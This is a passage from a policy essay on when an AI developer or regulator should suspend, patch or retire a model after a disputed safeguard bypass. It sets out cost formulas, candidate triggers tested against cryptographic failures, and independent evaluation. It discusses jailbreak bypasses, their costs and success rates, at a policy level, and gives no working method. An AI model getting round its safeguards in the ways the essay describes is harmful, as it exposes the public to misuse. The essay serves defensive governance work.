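3. The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
4. The risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe from the model as deployed, even with its safeguards working.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models, and in extreme cases could restrict access to models already in use. Anthropic also lists possible limits on the agency. It might have to go to court for each remedy, and might not be allowed to act on its own view of the risk. It would have to treat models of equal capability alike, and developers could ask for quick judicial review. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, a provisional order could take effect at once and lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

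A provisional order would answer much of the argument for executive action. It would be as fast as the June order, but the government would have to defend its evidence before a judge by a fixed date. With a ten-day limit, for example, officials would have had to explain their case against Fable 5 by 22 June, while the model was still offline.

But the proposal would have made it hard to act on Amazon's report. Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic, so it could not count as an independent evaluator. The report alone would not have met any of the four conditions, and the agency might not have been free to judge the report itself. The proposal requires developers to engage evaluators regularly, mainly to review risk reports that come out every six months, but Amazon found its bypass within days of the launch. A statute based on this proposal would also have to let the agency order an urgent,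 independent test of a reported bypass.

The proposal also covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These limits spare small companies a heavy burden, but they could exempt a small developer with a dangerous model. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem and suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities later.

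A statute that set fixed test scores would soon be obsolete. Anthropic writes in its safety policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A statute whose only standard was "unreasonable risk" would leave officials about as much discretion as they had in June. A more practical statute would set the procedure (who tests the bypass, how soon, against which other models, and who hears an appeal) and let an agency update the technical thresholds.

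### Who could judge a disputed bypass

Anyone judging a contested bypass needs access to the model and the report, no stake in the answer, and the freedom to publish their conclusion. Nobody met all four conditions in June. Moussouris had read Amazon's report, but Anthropic had chosen her as its reviewer.

CAISI had the access and the expertise, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the order. A finding that the bypass was harmless would have embarrassed the department. CAISI's tests may still be right, but outsiders would have more reason to trust them if it published its results even when they contradicted the secretary. The NSA is less neutral, since it reportedly pushed for controls before the release. The UK AI Security Institute had no part in the order and has more published experience with bypasses than most, but it depends on American companies for access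 and has no authority over them.

In October, OpenAI called on governments to build stronger public institutions that test models before release and support independent assessments (*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*).

Since the autumn, outside evaluators have also worked inside the companies. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators place in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and narrower publishing rights.

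OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements would help in a dispute like the one in June. An evaluator with an employee's access could probably rerun the bypass on the version of the model that Amazon had tested and read the records of the original sessions. METR works at both companies, so it could give Fable 5 and an OpenAI model the same hard tasks and measure the capability gain, if its agreements allow that. Redactions would do little harm as long as METR could still publish its verdict, because the details of a working bypass should stay secret anyway. A delay could do more harm, because Fable 5 was back in service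 after 19 days and a report held up for a month would have come too late to influence the decision.

The formal outside reviews in Anthropic's safety policy are too slow to guide a withdrawal decision, since reviewers have 30 days to comment. The company is required to commission a review only if it has heavily redacted a risk report on a model that can automate AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

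The embedded evaluators may not be the right people for this work. METR and Apollo Research are best known for studying what models can do on their own and whether they deceive people, while FAR.AI and the UK institute have specialised more in getting past safeguards. OpenAI's agreed scopes may not include bypasses. The evaluators also depend on the companies for continued access, which could make them cautious about a finding that would take a client's main product off the market. Anthropic has proposed some remedies for this, such as paying evaluators from a common industry fund and randomly assigning highly rated ones to developers in important cases.

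The comparison with bank examiners also overlooks that examiners work for a regulator that can restrict a bank's business. METR has no such authority. If METR concluded that a bypass was dangerous and Anthropic disagreed, METR could publish its view, but the model would stay online unless Anthropic changed its mind or a government found a legal way to intervene.

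## Possible thresholds, tested on past cases

METR can publish a verdict on a bypass, but someone still has to decide what to do in response, and in June neither Anthropic nor the government had published a rule for making that decision. The programmer Simon Willison quoted a report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that Fable 5's return might simply take an "attitude fix", after which everyone would feel "safe, secure and happy". Engineers cannot test whether that condition has been met. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks also sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision authority.

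### A rule for temporary suspension

Suppose a company learns of a contested bypass and expects to have a tested patch in *T* days. Let *p* be the probability that the bypass is serious, and *h* the added harm per day if it is. As before, *h* includes only harm that attackers could not do with the next best tool. Withdrawing the model causes its honest users and the company losses of *c* per day, plus a one-off loss *S* from the abrupt shutdown, such as broken software and hurried moves to a rival.

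If the model stays in service while engineers work on the patch, the expected harm is *phT*. Suspending it costs *cT* + *S*. Suspension is therefore the better choice when

(*ph* − *c*)*T* > *S*.

In an invented example, *p* = 0.2 and, in the same unit of money, *h* = 40, *c* = 5 and *S* = 20. The expected harm is 8 per day, which is 3 more than the daily loss from withdrawal. That difference adds up to the cost of the shutdown after 20 ÷ 3 ≈ 6.7 days. The company should suspend the model if the patch will take about 7 days or longer, and otherwise patch it while it stays in service.

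The 7 days mean nothing in themselves, because the inputs are made up. It is more useful to see how the answer changes with *p*, the number people dispute:

| Probability that the bypass is serious | Expected harm per day | Suspend if the patch will take longer than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | Never suspend |
| 15% | 6 | 20 days |
| 20% | 8 | 6.7 days |
| 30% | 12 | 2.9 days |
| 50% | 20 | 1.3 days |

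Two experts could easily put the probability at 10% and 30% after reading the same report. They would then disagree about a suspension even if they agreed on every other figure. It may help to ask them a simpler question, namely whether *p* is above the value at which the decision changes:

*p* = (*c* + *S*/*T*) ÷ *h*.

For a patch that takes 10 days, this is (5 + 2) ÷ 40 = 17.5%. A panel that cannot agree on an estimate might still agree on whether the figure is above or below 17.5%.

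The company can also prepare before anything goes wrong. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) recommend that developers and their safety-critical customers agree in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators. If such plans cut *S* from 20 to 5, suspension becomes worthwhile for any patch that takes more than 1.7 days.

A partial withdrawal may be better than either patching in service or full suspension. Suppose blocking all cybersecurity requests would prevent 80% of the harm but cause a one-off loss of 4 and a further loss of 1 per day. Over 10 days, the total loss, including harm, would be 80 with patching in service, 70 with full suspension and 30 with the partial block.

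Testing the bypass before deciding can avoid nearly as much loss. If a reliable test takes two days and the model stays up meanwhile, the expected harm during the test is 16. There is then a one-in-five chance that the company has to suspend the model for the remaining eight days, losing 60, which adds 12 to the expected loss. The total is 28, compared with 70 for suspending at once. But if *h* were 100 instead of 40, the expected loss from testing first would be 52. Suspending the model immediately, running the test and restoring service if the bypass turned out to be harmless would reduce that to 38.

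### A rule for permanent retirement

A system that keeps failing calls for a different calculation. If serious bypasses arrive at a rate of *r* per day and each stays open for *T* days, attackers have a working bypass for about a fraction *rT* of the time. The expected harm per day is *rTh*, and the company should retire the model when

*rTh* > *c*.

With *h* = 40, *c* = 5 and one serious bypass every 50 days, a 5-day patch time gives an expected harm of 4 per day, so the company should keep patching. A 10-day patch time gives 8, so it should retire the model. The break-even point is 6.25 days. (The formula counts a day twice when two bypasses overlap. If they arrive at random, the exposed share of the time is 1 − *e*^(−*rT*), which for a 10-day patch time is 18% instead of 20%.)

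Here *c* is the loss compared with the best replacement, so a good replacement lowers it, which helps explain why browser makers gave up SSL 3.0 so readily. If a replacement cuts *c* from 5 to 1, the break-even patch time falls to 1.25 days. For an algorithm with no possible patch, such as SIKE, *T* has no limit, and the decision depends only on whether *h* exceeds *c*.

Both *r* and *T* are hard to measure for an AI model. 0DIN called its eleven bypasses of Fable 5 a "pre-disclosure baseline" and expected to find more, but a count at one moment gives neither the rate at which new bypasses appear nor the share that are serious. The company may also never learn when the exposure time, *T*, began. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a classifier gap that it had failed to notice for eleven months. The exposure time could have been anything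 from zero, if nobody found the gap, to most of a year, if an attacker found it early.

The harm, *h*, also shrinks as downloadable models catch up, so a good argument for retiring a model may no longer be valid within months. For AI models, this favours a suspension with a review date over permanent retirement.

### Where the rules give bad answers

Both rules add up harm day by day, which does not suit weapon instructions because an attacker can save them within hours. Suspension may prevent little by the time a committee has estimated *T*.

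The arithmetic also becomes unstable when the harm is catastrophic. If an epidemic counts as a million units of harm, a 1-in-100,000 chance per day adds 10 units to the expected daily harm, twice what users lose from withdrawal. A 1-in-a-million chance adds only 1. Nobody can tell such small probabilities apart, so the decision would depend on a guess. Many people would also reject the idea that benefits to enough users can make up for an epidemic. For this kind of harm, it makes more sense to set a limit on acceptable risk and enforce it before release.

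When nobody has tested a bypass on difficult tasks, *p* is also little better than a guess, and the people who supply it have their own interests. Having someone else test the bypass would help, unlike a more elaborate formula.

Attackers also react to what the company does. From news of a suspension, they learn that a bypass exists and roughly where to look. After a patch, skilled attackers look for a variation, and most of the successful attacks in AI4I's tests were adaptive. Suppose attackers find a variation two days after each patch, and the company takes five more days to patch each one. Attackers would have a working bypass for five days out of every seven. Each repair would look quick, but with the figures above, the expected harm would be about 29 per day, far more than enough to justify retirement.

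### A limit on risk instead of a balance of costs

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed approach. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its setting. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer sets a limit on the harm its model may add and promises to stay below it, without weighing that harm against the model's benefits.

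Experts first estimate how many people per year will attempt a certain kind of large-scale harm (*a*) and how much damage an average success would do (*D*). The yearly risk is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *P*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *f*(*t*) describes how many days people are willing to spend on an attempt and *P*(*t*) is their chance of success after *t* days. The integral is simply the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The developer calculates *R* once for a world without the model and once for a world with it. The difference is the harm that the model adds.

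The risk model represents safeguards as time an attacker loses. The developer pays testers to get harmful answers out of the AI model and records how long they need. Suppose an attacker could use two answers a day from an unprotected model, and the safeguards add a day of work per answer. Sixty answers would then take 90 days instead of 30. An attacker who gives up after 30 days would have only 20 answers, the number they could have used in 10 days without the safeguards.

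Suppose there are 20 attempts a year and each success causes 1,000 units of damage. Suppose also that the average chance of success is 0.1% without the model, 0.2% with the safeguarded model and 2% with an unprotected one. The yearly risk is then 20, 40 or 400 units, so the safeguarded model adds 20 units a year. A bypass that defeated every safeguard would eventually add another 360 units a year, or about 1 per day, which the simpler rule calls *h*.

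Testing continues after launch. If the estimated risk is expected to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. Clymer and colleagues admit that the month is arbitrary, but they show how to check whether it is short enough by simulating a universal bypass that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the limit because a beginner needs a long time to turn answers into a weapon.

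This shows a weakness in the simple rule, which assumes that the full harm begins on the first day. Suppose instead that the harm rises steadily from zero to 40 per day over 90 days. With the other figures unchanged, suspension is worthwhile only if the patch will take more than about 127 days, rather than 7. When harm builds slowly, a company usually has time to patch.

The simulation also helps when experts disagree about a bypass, because they don't have to agree on *p*. The developer assumes the worst case and calculates how long the risk would stay below the limit. If that is three months, the model can stay in service while the experts argue for several weeks.

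However, the model covers only beginners with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks on an attempt. Clymer and colleagues leave faster kinds of harm as an open question, so their method would have been little help with Amazon's bypass, where officials feared what skilled hackers could do with Mythos 5's abilities. The model also assumes that news of a bypass does not attract more attackers. They call it "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and warn that overly cautious estimates could raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

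O'Brien and colleagues concentrate on procedure. They list five kinds of correction, from restricting certain users to shutting the model down, and want developers to decide beforehand what will trigger each one and who may order it. In one of their scenarios, a model starts misbehaving at night while the chief executive is asleep, and the head of the security team shuts it down without asking anyone. To limit the harm from false alarms, they suggest a low threshold for mild steps and a high one for drastic steps. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that developers need continuous logging and monitoring to support such corrections.

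Another of their scenarios comes close to the rule for *T*. Attackers find holes in a model's filters faster than the company can patch them, and the model gives out dangerous biological information. The company considers keeping the model available only to trusted customers, but decides that attackers could break into those accounts and withdraws the model for everyone. O'Brien and colleagues give no figure for how quickly a company must patch holes to avoid withdrawal.

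### Six candidate triggers

Officials and executives are unlikely to work through an integral when they have to decide quickly. They can apply a trigger, a condition they have agreed on in advance, in less time. At least six triggers are plausible.

The simplest threshold is to withdraw a model after any bypass. Nobody would have to judge severity, so a company could not avoid withdrawal by disputing it, and developers would have a strong reason to improve their safeguards before launch. But no leading model would stay in service for long. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimated in November 2026 that a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting past the chemical misuse safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts are independent, an attacker has an even chance of success after about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second.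 Mistaken reports would also be a problem. Kovacs reported that when a hacker claimed in June to have bypassed Fable 5, Anthropic found that some of the outputs had not come from that model.

Waiting for a universal bypass before withdrawing a system avoids most of these false alarms. Such a bypass can help with every step of an attack, and testers can check for one with a fixed set of requests, as FAR.AI does. Companies would still argue about whether a bypass counts as universal. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, Dario Amodei told senior officials in several calls before the order that Amazon had found a narrow bypass and not a full one. The trigger would also miss a narrow bypass that produces a single disastrous output. The UK AI Security Institute had found a universal bypass in every system it had tested by December 2025, so a strict version would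 have removed almost as many systems from the market as the first trigger.

A third possibility is to withdraw a model when a bypass costs less than a set sum. This is closest to how cryptographers judge attacks, and testers can measure the cost before anyone does harm. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the price of breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at under $300 each, so a threshold of $1,000 would have forced the withdrawal of both, but not of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The sum is hard to choose. If regulators wanted to stop the beginners in Clymer and colleagues' model, they might choose $30,000. FAR.AI's test could not show whether any model meets that standard, because it established only that breaking the two strongest costs more than about $14,000.

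Capability gain is the trigger closest to what a withdrawal can prevent. Anthropic has described a natural threshold for cybersecurity, which is a bypass that lets Fable 5 reliably find types of vulnerability that no other model can. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed rating bypasses by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which may bring the industry closer to a common measure. But capability gain is the hardest of the six triggers to measure, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about it in June.

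A deadline for a tested patch would let people who disagree about severity agree on what to do. If the company has not blocked the bypass within, say, 30 days, the model goes offline. The deadline gives companies a reason to prepare, and anyone can check whether it has passed. At present companies set their own timetables. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that companies contest the severity of findings and do not guarantee to act on any of them. Anthropic has promised round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting bypasses, but its announcement set no deadline for patches. A deadline would need to apply only to bypasses above a minimum severity, or else a trivial one that is hard to fix would take a model offline. A deadline could also tempt a company to block one wording of a bypass and declare the problem solved.

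Observed misuse is the strongest evidence that a bypass matters, and the trigger least likely to hurt honest users over a theoretical danger. But it also comes latest. In O'Brien and colleagues' biology example, the trigger is evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless agent that takes similar abilities to design, and by then the design may already be in circulation. The trigger also gives companies a reason not to look for misuse. Kovacs reports that Anthropic reviewed recent use of Fable 5 after the hacker's claim and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content, but a company with poor monitoring could report the same.

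### How the triggers would have performed

Past attacks on cryptographic systems provide a rough test of these triggers. In the table, "yes" means the trigger would have required withdrawal within weeks. For MD5 and SHA-1, withdrawal means ending their use in signatures. An attack counts as universal if it works against everyone who uses the system in the same way. The cost threshold is $250,000, about what the EFF spent on its DES-cracking machine, and the patch deadline is 30 days. A deadline trigger takes effect as soon as it is clear no patch will arrive in time.

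| Trigger | MD5, 2008 | SHA-1, 2005 | SHA-1, 2017 | Dual_EC, 2007 | SIKE, 2022 | Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Better decision in hindsight** | Withdraw | Plan a withdrawal | Withdraw | Withdraw | Withdraw | Patch, on the public evidence |
| Any bypass | Yes, right | Yes, too early | Yes, right | Yes, right | Yes, right | Yes, wrong |
| Universal bypass | Yes, right | Yes, too early | Yes, right | Unclear | Yes, right | No, right |
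| Cost below $250,000 | Yes, right | No, right | Yes, right | Unclear | Yes, right | Probably, wrong |
| Large capability gain | Yes, right | No, right | No, wrong | Unclear | Yes, right | No, right |
| No tested patch in 30 days | No, wrong | Yes, too early | Unclear | No, wrong | Yes, right | No, right |
| Observed misuse | No, wrong | No, right | No, wrong | No, wrong | No, wrong | No, right |

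MD5 certificates could be patched with random serial numbers, but Microsoft's licensing service did not use them. Users of Dual_EC could protect themselves by generating their own points, but Kelsey knew of nobody who did. A deadline trigger should therefore depend on whether people have applied the patch. In 2017, only software that ran the collision-detection tool had a patch for SHA-1.

The first SHA-1 collision gave attackers little they could use, so it would not have met a threshold based on capability gain. Three entries for Dual_EC are unclear because the attack took almost no effort for anyone who knew the secret number but was infeasible for everyone else.

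The verdict on Fable 5 is the least certain. If a harder test showed that the technique gave access to the full abilities of Mythos 5, the entry for capability gain would change to "yes", and the entry for a universal bypass probably would too. Suspension would then look like the right decision.

"Any bypass" gives the right answer in four of the six cases, but only because it triggers withdrawal in all six and withdrawal was the better decision in four. These cases are famous largely because something went wrong, so a fair test also needs systems that survived, such as AES. The 2011 attack on AES would have set off "any bypass", "universal bypass" and "no tested patch", and each would have retired a cipher that is still sound 15 years later. The cost and capability gain thresholds would both have left AES in service.

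Those two thresholds do best overall, but six or seven cases are far too few to choose between them. The evidence against relying on observed misuse is stronger, because that threshold missed all four cases that called for withdrawal.

### What does not carry over to AI

Universality is a much less useful trigger in cryptography, where it hardly distinguishes one attack from another. A fault in an algorithm is present in every correct implementation, so nearly every attack on the mathematics is universal in this sense. Bypasses of AI models can be either narrow or universal, and the difference is important.

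A cost threshold for AI safeguards has to use two numbers, the price of finding a bypass and the price of using one that somebody has already found. Leurent and Peyrin estimated that each new chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1 would cost $45,000, so the price kept limiting attackers after the method became public. An AI bypass may cost $14,000 to find, but once someone posts it on a forum, others can immediately copy it for free.

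The patch deadline would work better for AI than it did for cryptography. An AI developer can usually block a known technique within days or weeks, so missing the deadline would be a meaningful sign of trouble. Observed misuse would also work somewhat better as a threshold for hosted models, at least when attackers have to use the model long enough to appear in the company's records.

### Combining the triggers

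Requiring two triggers before withdrawal reduces false alarms but misses more serious bypasses. Suppose each trigger catches 80% of serious bypasses and wrongly flags 20% of minor ones, and their mistakes are independent. Requiring both would flag only 4% of minor bypasses but catch 64% of serious ones. Requiring either one would catch 96% of serious bypasses and flag 36% of minor ones. The choice depends on the harm, and a regulator would probably accept more false alarms for biological weapons than for routine hacking tools.

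A better approach uses different triggers for different steps, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. Any credible report would require the developer to preserve the disputed version of the model and let outsiders test it within a few days. A low-effort or universal bypass would trigger a partial block in the meantime. Full suspension would follow only if the capability gain was large and no patch was likely before the break-even time.

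A default rule would help in the remaining cases, where nobody can measure the capability gain because one side has the evidence. If the developer refused a fair test, officials would treat the gain as large. If the government refused to show its evidence to an independent reviewer, its order would lapse. In 2004, the NSA privately refused to generate *Q* in a way that others could check. Had it refused publicly, the first half of this rule would have removed Dual_EC in 2007. The second half would have put pressure on officials in June, who had given Anthropic only verbal evidence.

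The combined rule would have withdrawn MD5, Dual_EC and SIKE, kept AES, and led to a partial block of Fable 5 at most. It would have been slow only with SHA-1 in 2017. These results are limited evidence for the rule, because anyone can design a rule to fit cases whose outcomes they already know. The next contested bypass will be a fairer test if someone writes the rule down beforehand.

### A bypass that works on every model

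All of this assumes that a company can reduce harm by withdrawing its own model. Suppose instead that five rival companies' models share a serious bypass, and attackers do 40 units of harm per day as long as any of the models is available. A company that suspends only its own model still incurs *c* and *S* but prevents no harm, because attackers switch to another model. Under the rule above, each company should therefore keep its model running.

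If all five acted together, they would prevent the full 40. With the earlier figures, they would lose 25 per day plus 100 for the shutdowns, so a joint suspension would be worthwhile if

(40 − 25)*T* > 100,

which means a patch time of more than 6.7 days. The real break-even time would be longer, since honest users could no longer turn to a rival and would lose more than 25 per day. Still, there is a range in which every company is right to keep its model running by its own calculation and all of them together are wrong.

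Website certificates posed a similar problem, because no certification authority wanted to lose customers by giving up SHA-1 alone. The CA/Browser Forum solved it by setting a common date for all of them to stop using it. For AI models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest adapting the way software companies handle shared flaws, in which a coordinator privately warns every affected vendor so that they can prepare a fix before the public learns of the flaw. They note that competition law may limit what rivals can share, so a government might have to bring them together. A joint suspension could not cover models that people had already downloaded, and it would achieve little if one of those had the same abilities and the same weakness.

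A company that withdraws its newest model normally sends users to the previous one, which may have the same weakness. The old bypass that Struppek and colleagues reused on DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how easily a weakness can persist from one version to the next. The company therefore needs to try the bypass on the older model before switching users to it.
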